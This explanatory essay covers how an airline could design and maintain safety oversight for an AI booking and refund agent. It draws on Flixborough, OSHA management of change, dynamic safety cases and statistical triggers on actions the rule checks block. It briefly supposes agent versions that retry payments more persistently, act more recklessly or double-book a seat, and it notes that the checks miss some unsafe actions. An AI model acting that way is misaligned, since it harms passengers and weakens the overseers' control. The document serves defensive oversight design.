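In Germany, the wait for an individual authorisation is much longer than the wait for a declaration. Bayernportal's *Unmanned aircraft; submission of the operating declaration in the "special" operating category* gives 1 to 7 days for a complete declaration, with a fee of €200. FIM-Portal's *Betriebsgenehmigung für Drohnenflüge mit einem Risiko beantragen ("spezielle" Kategorie)*, an official description of the service, gives 3 to 12 weeks for an individual authorisation. The industry association UAV DACH disputes that figure. In its 2025 paper *Geografische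 Gebiete § 21h LuftVO*, members report an average of about 30 weeks, even for renewals. The association is lobbying for looser rules and gives no data behind the average, but its members have first-hand experience of the wait.

Some of the queue may come from operators applying in the wrong category. UAV DACH says that some operators seek a specific-category authorisation for flights that are safe enough for the open category, to avoid needing separate permits for places such as motorways. These applications take up case officers' time that riskier operations need.

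Britain has left the European Union but has a similar system. Its only predefined assessment, PDRA01, covers drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Specific Category overview*, operators need a full assessment to fly beyond sight, drop objects, fly close to crowds or use a swarm. These boundaries are easy to check, so it is simple to tell which assessment an operation needs.

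When the CAA launched its online service, PDRA01 made up 90% of Specific Category applications (CAA, *Online applications in the Specific Category*). A PDRA01 application takes about 15 minutes and costs £524 a year, and the CAA aims to answer within 24 hours (CAA, *Apply for a PDRA01 Operational Authorisation*). Fixed fees for a UK SORA-based authorisation range from £2,422 at level 1 to £17,300 at levels 5 and 6, plus £346 for each extra hour of assessment (CAA, *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation*).

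The CAA sets these charges to cover its costs, so they give a rough idea of r and d. If the 90% share still holds and the other 10% of applications are all at level 3, which costs £10,380, the average fee is

0.9 × £524 + 0.1 × £10,380 ≈ £1,510

About 69% of that comes from the one application in ten that needs a full assessment.

The trade association ARPAS-UK reports that PDRA01 approval used to take six weeks. It became faster when the CAA stopped asking applicants to upload their operations manuals and asked them only to confirm that they had one. The CAA can demand the manual and flight logs later, and suspend or revoke the authorisation if the operator fails to provide them. Part of the time saved therefore came from moving the check to after approval, so the shorter wait doesn't show that operators are as careful as before. The airline could run similar audits by having staff study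 1% of the plans approved using a template. At ten minutes each, those 100 plans would take about 17 hours of staff time a day.

Even a full SORA is closer to an analysis of a new template than of a single plan, because a British authorisation lasts 12 months and can cover many flights. In Germany, however, an operator with an authorisation still needs consent every time a drone crosses one of roughly 200,000 restricted areas. UAV DACH estimates that this can take up to 13 hours of work per kilometre flown. With that much work, many flights aren't worth making even if they are safe.

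### Which plans can wait

A passenger who gets a refund on Thursday instead of Wednesday usually loses very little, so the airline could analyse most refunds overnight, but not a change to tonight's flight. The airline has to weigh the cost of the delay against the harm that a longer analysis could prevent, and that harm depends on how much of a mistake the airline can undo:

expected lasting loss = chance of a mistake × size of the loss × share that can't be recovered

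Halving the share that can't be recovered therefore helps as much as halving the chance of a mistake. With invented figures, three of the agent's plans might compare like this:

| Plan | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Share that can't be recovered | Expected lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a seat while holding the old one | 1 in 50 | $300 | 5% | $0.30 |
| Refund a fare | 1 in 200 | $400 | 50% | $1 |
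| Email an itinerary to a new address | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | 100% | $20 |

Only the email justifies a $5 review, but if the airline ranked plans only by the chance of a mistake, it would review the seat change first and the email last. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes in such emails, a review prevents $16 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile as long as the wait costs the passenger less than $11.

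Some guards already account for whether a step can be undone. The rule-based part of TAS multiplies the risk score of a read-only step by 0.8 and that of an irreversible step by 2.2. The second weight is less than three times the first, but the share of the loss that can't be recovered differs twentyfold in the table, so an airline using TAS would probably want weights that are further apart. Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0, for an easily reversed change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.

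Engineers who use Claude Code make similar judgements for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who checks every call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set Claude Code not to approve emails and messages to other people automatically. He did this because he doesn't like the agent to act for him when he is communicating with someone, but the setting also covers actions that are hard to take back.

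Many actions can be undone only for a while. The airline can restore a cancelled seat until somebody else buys it, and can stop a refund until the bank processes it. It could lengthen that period, for example by holding refunds and sending them to the bank at the end of the day. If an analysis found a problem in the afternoon, the airline could still stop a payment the agent approved that morning, and the passenger would receive her money only slightly later.

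The agent can also begin the reversible steps while the analysis is running. For tonight's flight, it could hold the last seat, then wait 30 seconds for the result before cancelling the old booking. If the booking system can't hold a seat, the airline has to choose between a quick rule check and an analysis that may take so long that the passenger loses the seat. Staff should make that choice when they analyse the template, because nobody will have time to consider it while other customers are trying to buy the seat.

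## When a design-time analysis must be redone

Analysing a refund template once saves an airline money only while the template, the tools and the passengers remain as they were during the analysis. Process engineers keep their studies valid through management of change, a procedure that requires a safety review before each change. Few companies appreciated the need for such a procedure until the explosion at Flixborough in 1974.

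### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The plant heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, to 155°C under pressure in a row of reactors. In late March 1974 staff found a crack in Reactor 5. The next day managers decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a pipe, although they did not know why it had cracked. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, quotes the Court of Inquiry's finding that nobody at the meeting appears to have seen the job as "anything other than a routine plumbing job".

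The openings on the neighbouring reactors were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. One opening was lower than the other, so the pipe needed bends, and the fitters joined it to the reactors with flexible bellows. Staff calculated that the pipe could withstand normal working pressure but, according to AIChE's *Flixborough Case History*, did not consider the bending and thrust that this pressure would cause in a crooked pipe. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. An engineer sketched some supports, but nobody built them, and a few scaffold poles took the weight. Nobody pressure-tested the finished assembly.

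The bypass held for about two months. Later calculations, reported by The Chemical Engineer (2024), showed that it could withstand normal operation but that the bellows would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. On Saturday 1 June, during a start-up, the pressure and temperature were more severe than any the pipe had been exposed to, and it ruptured. Eighteen of the 28 people killed were in the control room. The Department of Employment's official report, *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), notes that many more people would have been on site on an ordinary working day.

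Hansard (1975), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives the Court's conclusion about the bypass: "The integrity of a well-designed and constructed plant had thereby been destroyed." Even a thorough hazard analysis of the original design would no longer have described the actual plant. A review every five years would probably not have helped either, since the chance of one falling within a given two months is 1 in 30.

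Two less obvious changes came before the bypass. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to deal with an earlier small leak, and nitrates in the treated water cracked the steel. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not replaced him, so no suitably qualified mechanical engineer remained on site to object to the pipe. Mundy doubts that a formal review of the spraying would necessarily have revealed the danger. The reviewers would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how it could crack the steel. He adds that companies still don't consistently review changes of staff.

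### What American plants must review

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and buildings that affect a hazardous process. Before a change, the company must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, who has to authorise it, and whether the operating procedures need to change.

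Under the accompanying guidance, which is not binding, changes include revisions to computer programs and new alarm settings. Operators also need a review to run the plant outside its established pressure or temperature limits, even if they change no equipment.

The main exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. For example, a fitter can replace a worn steel valve with another that meets the same specification. The guidance gives a change from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change that should be evaluated.

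This exemption is safe only if the specification includes everything the hazard analysis relied on. Suppose the airline moves its payment system to a new server that accepts the same commands. The old server recorded a pending refund almost instantly, but the new one takes ten seconds, during which the agent can send the refund again. If the specification had no limit on recording time, the new server would count as a replacement in kind even though it made double refunds possible again.

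Temporary changes need the same review as permanent ones. The guidance attributes a number of catastrophes to them. It recommends a time limit because temporary changes tend to become permanent, as Citigroup's pandemic price threshold nearly did. Mundy advises managers to track how many temporary changes have passed their due dates. He also describes a faster process for emergencies, such as a problem on a night shift when few engineers are available, in which staff do a shortened review at once and a fuller one at the first opportunity. This is safe only if someone competent to make the first decision is always on duty.

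A company must also do a safety review before restarting a plant after a significant modification. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate, the operators are trained and the change went through the management-of-change process. At Flixborough, this review would have found that the bypass had no design.

Finally, a qualified team must update and revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years to make sure it still matches the process. The team can start from the existing study, which is one reason the guidance recommends that analysts record and keep their assumptions.

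The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, to protect people and the environment around a plant. It also requires management of change and a revalidation every five years, and a revalidation done for OSHA satisfies the EPA's requirement, according to J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken many requirements it had added in 2024. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would leave the management-of-change requirement and the five-year interval unchanged. It was still a proposal in August, when the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year and advised companies to follow the existing rules until then (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

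One proposed cut could make revalidation harder by no longer requiring companies to record why they declined a recommendation from a hazard analysis. They would still have to document how they resolved it, but a team revalidating the analysis five years later might not learn which assumption had made the recommendation seem unnecessary.

### Reviews by calendar, event and evidence

A calendar trigger, such as the five-year revalidation, requires a review on a fixed date whether or not anyone has noticed a change. The review can catch the combined effect of many small changes that each seemed harmless. But if a serious change happens at a random time, the next review is on average two and a half years away, and the airline's agent would propose about 9 million plans before then.

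An event trigger requires a review when something happens, such as an accident or, under management of change, a proposed change. OSHA also requires companies to start investigating within 48 hours after any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. This includes near misses, which for the airline would include a double refund that a clerk stopped. Event triggers are quick but depend on somebody recognising the event. At Flixborough nobody thought of spraying water on a reactor as a change to the plant, and at Knight Capital the technician didn't know he had missed a server.

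An evidence trigger requires a review when measurements contradict an assumption in the analysis. It can respond to changes that nobody announced. If fraudsters discover a new way to phrase refund requests, the airline has changed nothing and may have no incident to investigate, but more refunds may go to recently added cards. An evidence trigger works only for assumptions that the analysts wrote down and somebody can measure.

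Each kind makes up for a weakness in the others, so the airline needs all three. The hard part is deciding how sensitive each should be.

### What can invalidate an analysis of an AI agent

A chemical plant may keep the same reactors for decades, but an airline could change almost every part of its agent within a year. Four common changes can each invalidate part of the hazard analysis:

| Change | Assumption it may break | Work to redo |
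|---|---|---|
| A new version of the AI model | The agent waits for a cancellation to go through before it starts a refund | Retest every constraint that depends on how the agent behaves |
| A new tool for moving loyalty points | Refunds and vouchers are the only ways to give a passenger something of value | Analyse the tool and how it combines with the others |
| Permission to refund up to $5,000 instead of $1,000 | One mistaken refund can't cost more than $1,000 | Reassess the possible losses and the limit on total refunds |
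| Access for travel agencies | The person writing is usually one of the travellers | Review every hazard that involves identity or consent |

The team rarely has to redo everything. If the agent already has 30 actions, a 31st adds four STPA headings and 31² − 30² = 61 ordered pairs. At ten minutes a pair, the new pairs take about ten hours, compared with 150 hours for the original 900. This saving assumes the new tool doesn't change the old pairs. A loyalty-points tool might change them, because a passenger who can turn points into cash has a new reason to cancel and rebook.

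A new model version is the hardest case because it can't count as a replacement in kind. A valve's specification can list its material, size and pressure rating, but nobody can write a specification for a language model that covers everything the analysts assumed about it, such as how it responds to an angry passenger or what it does after a time-out. A higher score on a set of test tasks doesn't show that those assumptions still hold, since the new version may complete more bookings and also retry failed payments more persistently.

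The airline may not know that the model has changed. If it requests the model by a general name, the supplier can switch that name to a new version without any action by the airline. The airline can avoid this by requesting a specific dated version, if the supplier offers one, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

### Linking the analysis to its assumptions

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A dynamic safety case also links the argument to measurements from the running system, so when an assumption fails, staff can see which part of the argument no longer holds.

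The airline's team might claim that no passenger receives more in total than she is due. The evidence is a set of tests on the payment system, and one assumption is that the system records every pending refund within a second. A monitor measures the recording time. If it rises to ten seconds, the software immediately hands refunds over to staff, and the team re-examines the overpayment claim. The team doesn't need to reopen the analysis of seat changes, because it doesn't rely on the payment system.

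*Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on self-driving systems, develops a framework that starts with a design-time safety argument and its assumptions. During operation, detectors check for signs of broken assumptions, such as images unlike the training data, and the software responds according to the estimated risk. The demonstrations used a small remote-controlled car and a driving simulator, so they don't show how many assumptions engineers could track on a full-sized car in traffic.

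An immediate response, such as slowing a car or sending refunds to staff, limits the harm for now, but somebody still has to find out why the assumption failed and redo the analysis. If the airline automated only the immediate response, it might send refunds to staff every afternoon for months without anyone correcting the analysis.

Diemert and Weber's version of STPA for self-adaptive systems helps analysts find the assumptions to monitor. Analysts using ordinary STPA can easily concentrate on the part that performs the system's task. With Diemert and Weber's method, they also examine the part that changes the system's behaviour, and consider what would happen if it used old information, chose an unsafe setting or applied the right setting too late.

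One test case was a water heater that switches between prepared controller settings, each safe only in certain conditions. Before switching, the heater has to add evidence to its safety case that the conditions for the new setting hold. But the software might be slow to record a change in the flow of incoming water. The heater would then switch to a setting meant for the earlier conditions and overheat the water, even if the design-time analysis of each setting was correct.

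The check can also rely on a bad model. In another of their examples, an underwater vehicle chooses its speed using a model of how its sensors lose accuracy as it moves faster. If the model is wrong, the vehicle confirms that the speed is acceptable and then collects inaccurate data. The airline's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it carefully checked a refund against last year's fare rules.

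Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions for the heater, 29 for a wireless sensor network and 45 for the underwater vehicle. These results show that analysts can apply the method to different systems. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get similar results, or whether the method finds more hazards than ordinary STPA.

### A trigger based on blocked actions

Suppose the airline's analysts assumed that the rule checks would block one action per 1,000 plans. They relied on this rate because the checks miss some unsafe actions, so if the agent attempts twice as many, about twice as many will probably get through. With 10,000 plans a day, the airline should see about 10 blocked actions, but one day it sees 25.

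If blocked actions occur independently at the assumed rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing at least 25:

P(25 or more) = 1 − e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 10²/2! + … + 10²⁴/24!) ≈ 0.00005

That is about 1 in 21,000, so the airline should conclude that something has changed, though the count doesn't show what. The agent may have become more reckless, passengers may be asking for different things, or someone may have tightened a rule.

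A low threshold causes many needless reviews, but if it is raised too far, a real change may go unnoticed for days. The last column below gives the chance of a trigger on any one day after the true rate has doubled to 20.

| Blocked actions needed in a day | Needless triggers at the assumed rate | Chance of a trigger if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 a year | 84% |
| 20 | About 1 a year | 53% |
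| 25 | About 1 in 58 years | 16% |

With a daily threshold of 25, the airline would take six days on average to notice the doubling. Counting over a week works better for a change of this size. The airline would expect 70 blocked actions a week and could set the threshold at 105, which would cause a needless trigger less than once in 10,000 weeks. If the rate doubled, the weekly total would pass 105 more than 99% of the time. The daily count is still worth keeping because it would catch a fault that blocks 500 actions in a morning before the end of the week.

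The calculation assumes that blocked actions are independent, and the result changes greatly if they are not. Agents often repeat a blocked call. If this agent always tried three times, blocked actions would come in threes, and a day with 25 or more would occur by chance about once in 136 days instead of once in 21,000. The airline can largely avoid this problem by counting bookings with at least one blocked action. A storm that sends hundreds of passengers to the agent with the same problem would still produce a cluster, so staff should compare the count with similar days before they conclude that the analysis is wrong.

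An unusually low count also matters. At the assumed rate, a day with no blocked actions should happen only about once in 22,000 days. If one occurs, it is more likely that the checks have stopped running than that the agent has become safer.

### Analysing some changes in advance

Some regulators let a company include future changes in the first analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised them in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, how it will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application, as long as it follows the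 plan.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and specify in advance the test set and the minimum share of strokes the new version must detect. If the new version falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Looking for tumours would be a different use, which would normally need a new application.

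The EU's AI Act has a similar rule on substantial modification. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and another after any substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

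An airline's refund agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but the airline could write its own similar plan. The plan might allow any new version of the current model, with the same tools and limits, if it passes a fixed series of tests. Staff would replay 3,000 recorded requests on a copy of the booking database. If a particular kind of failure never occurred, they could be 95% confident that its rate on similar requests was below 1 in 1,000. A new tool, a higher refund limit or a new type of user would fall outside the plan and need a separate analysis.

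After the tests, the new version could handle a small share of real passengers. A week's trial on 1% of plans would cover 700 plans, with less than one blocked action expected, which is too few to reveal a doubled rate. A trial on 10% would cover 7,000 plans, with about seven blocked actions expected, so the airline would learn more but expose more passengers to any new fault. The airline should keep the old version ready in case the trial goes badly.

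This kind of plan suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model better than an airline that buys one, because the manufacturer knows what it changed and can design a test around it. The airline may know only that a supplier considers the new version better, so its tests have to cover all of the agent's tasks. Even then, they can miss a new behavior that none of the recorded requests triggers.

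### When reviews become a formality

Reviews can become careless if they are triggered too often. Suppose the airline adopts a new model version every six weeks, edits the agent's instructions every week and changes a tool every month. That makes about 73 changes a year. If each needs a meeting and several signatures, people will soon sign without reading, just as some permit issuers ticked boxes without checking. Mundy wants people who approve changes to take the responsibility seriously and not see it as "a bureaucratic exercise", but urging them to do so is unlikely to be enough when a similar form arrives every few days.

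He also warns that a slow process can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it. An engineer who finds the cause of a double refund might then have to either leave the fault in place for two weeks or fix it without telling anyone.

Evidence triggers add to the burden because each one can raise a false alarm. If the airline monitors 40 independent assumptions and sets every threshold as loosely as 16 blocked actions a day, it will get about two false alarms a day. With thresholds as strict as 25 a day, it will get about one every year and a half. Strict thresholds on weekly totals are therefore better for most assumptions, with faster triggers kept for failures that could do serious harm within hours.

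The OSHA guidance suggests matching the review to the change. If the effects are minor and well understood, an authorised person can go through a checklist and tell the people affected. A complex change may need a new hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The airline could use a checklist if it rewords the greeting and a full team if it gives travel agencies access. Somebody will occasionally misclassify a change, and many minor edits can add up to a large change, so the airline still needs to review the whole agent periodically.

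If the model changes every six weeks, a full HAZOP, which can also take six weeks, could finish just as a new version replaces the one it studied. Even if the team reviewed the whole agent twice a year, four or five versions would arrive between reviews. The airline therefore can't base most of its safety argument on a detailed study of how one version behaves.

The airline can base more of the argument on parts that change slowly. A refund limit built into the payment system holds for every version of the model, but the airline has to retest an instruction to the agent with each new version. If the analysis produced 40 constraints and ordinary software enforces 30 of them, staff could concentrate on the other 10 for most new versions. Moving one of those 10 into the booking system would save nine tests a year.

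If the original team left out a hazard because no earlier model could have caused it, the 30 constraints would not cover it. For example, a new version might be the first to write its own small programs and call several tools at once, and it could promise the last seat on a flight to two passengers before either booking was complete. A change in what the model can do is therefore a better reason for a full analysis than a new version number, and the airline should test for new abilities before deciding that a checklist is enough.
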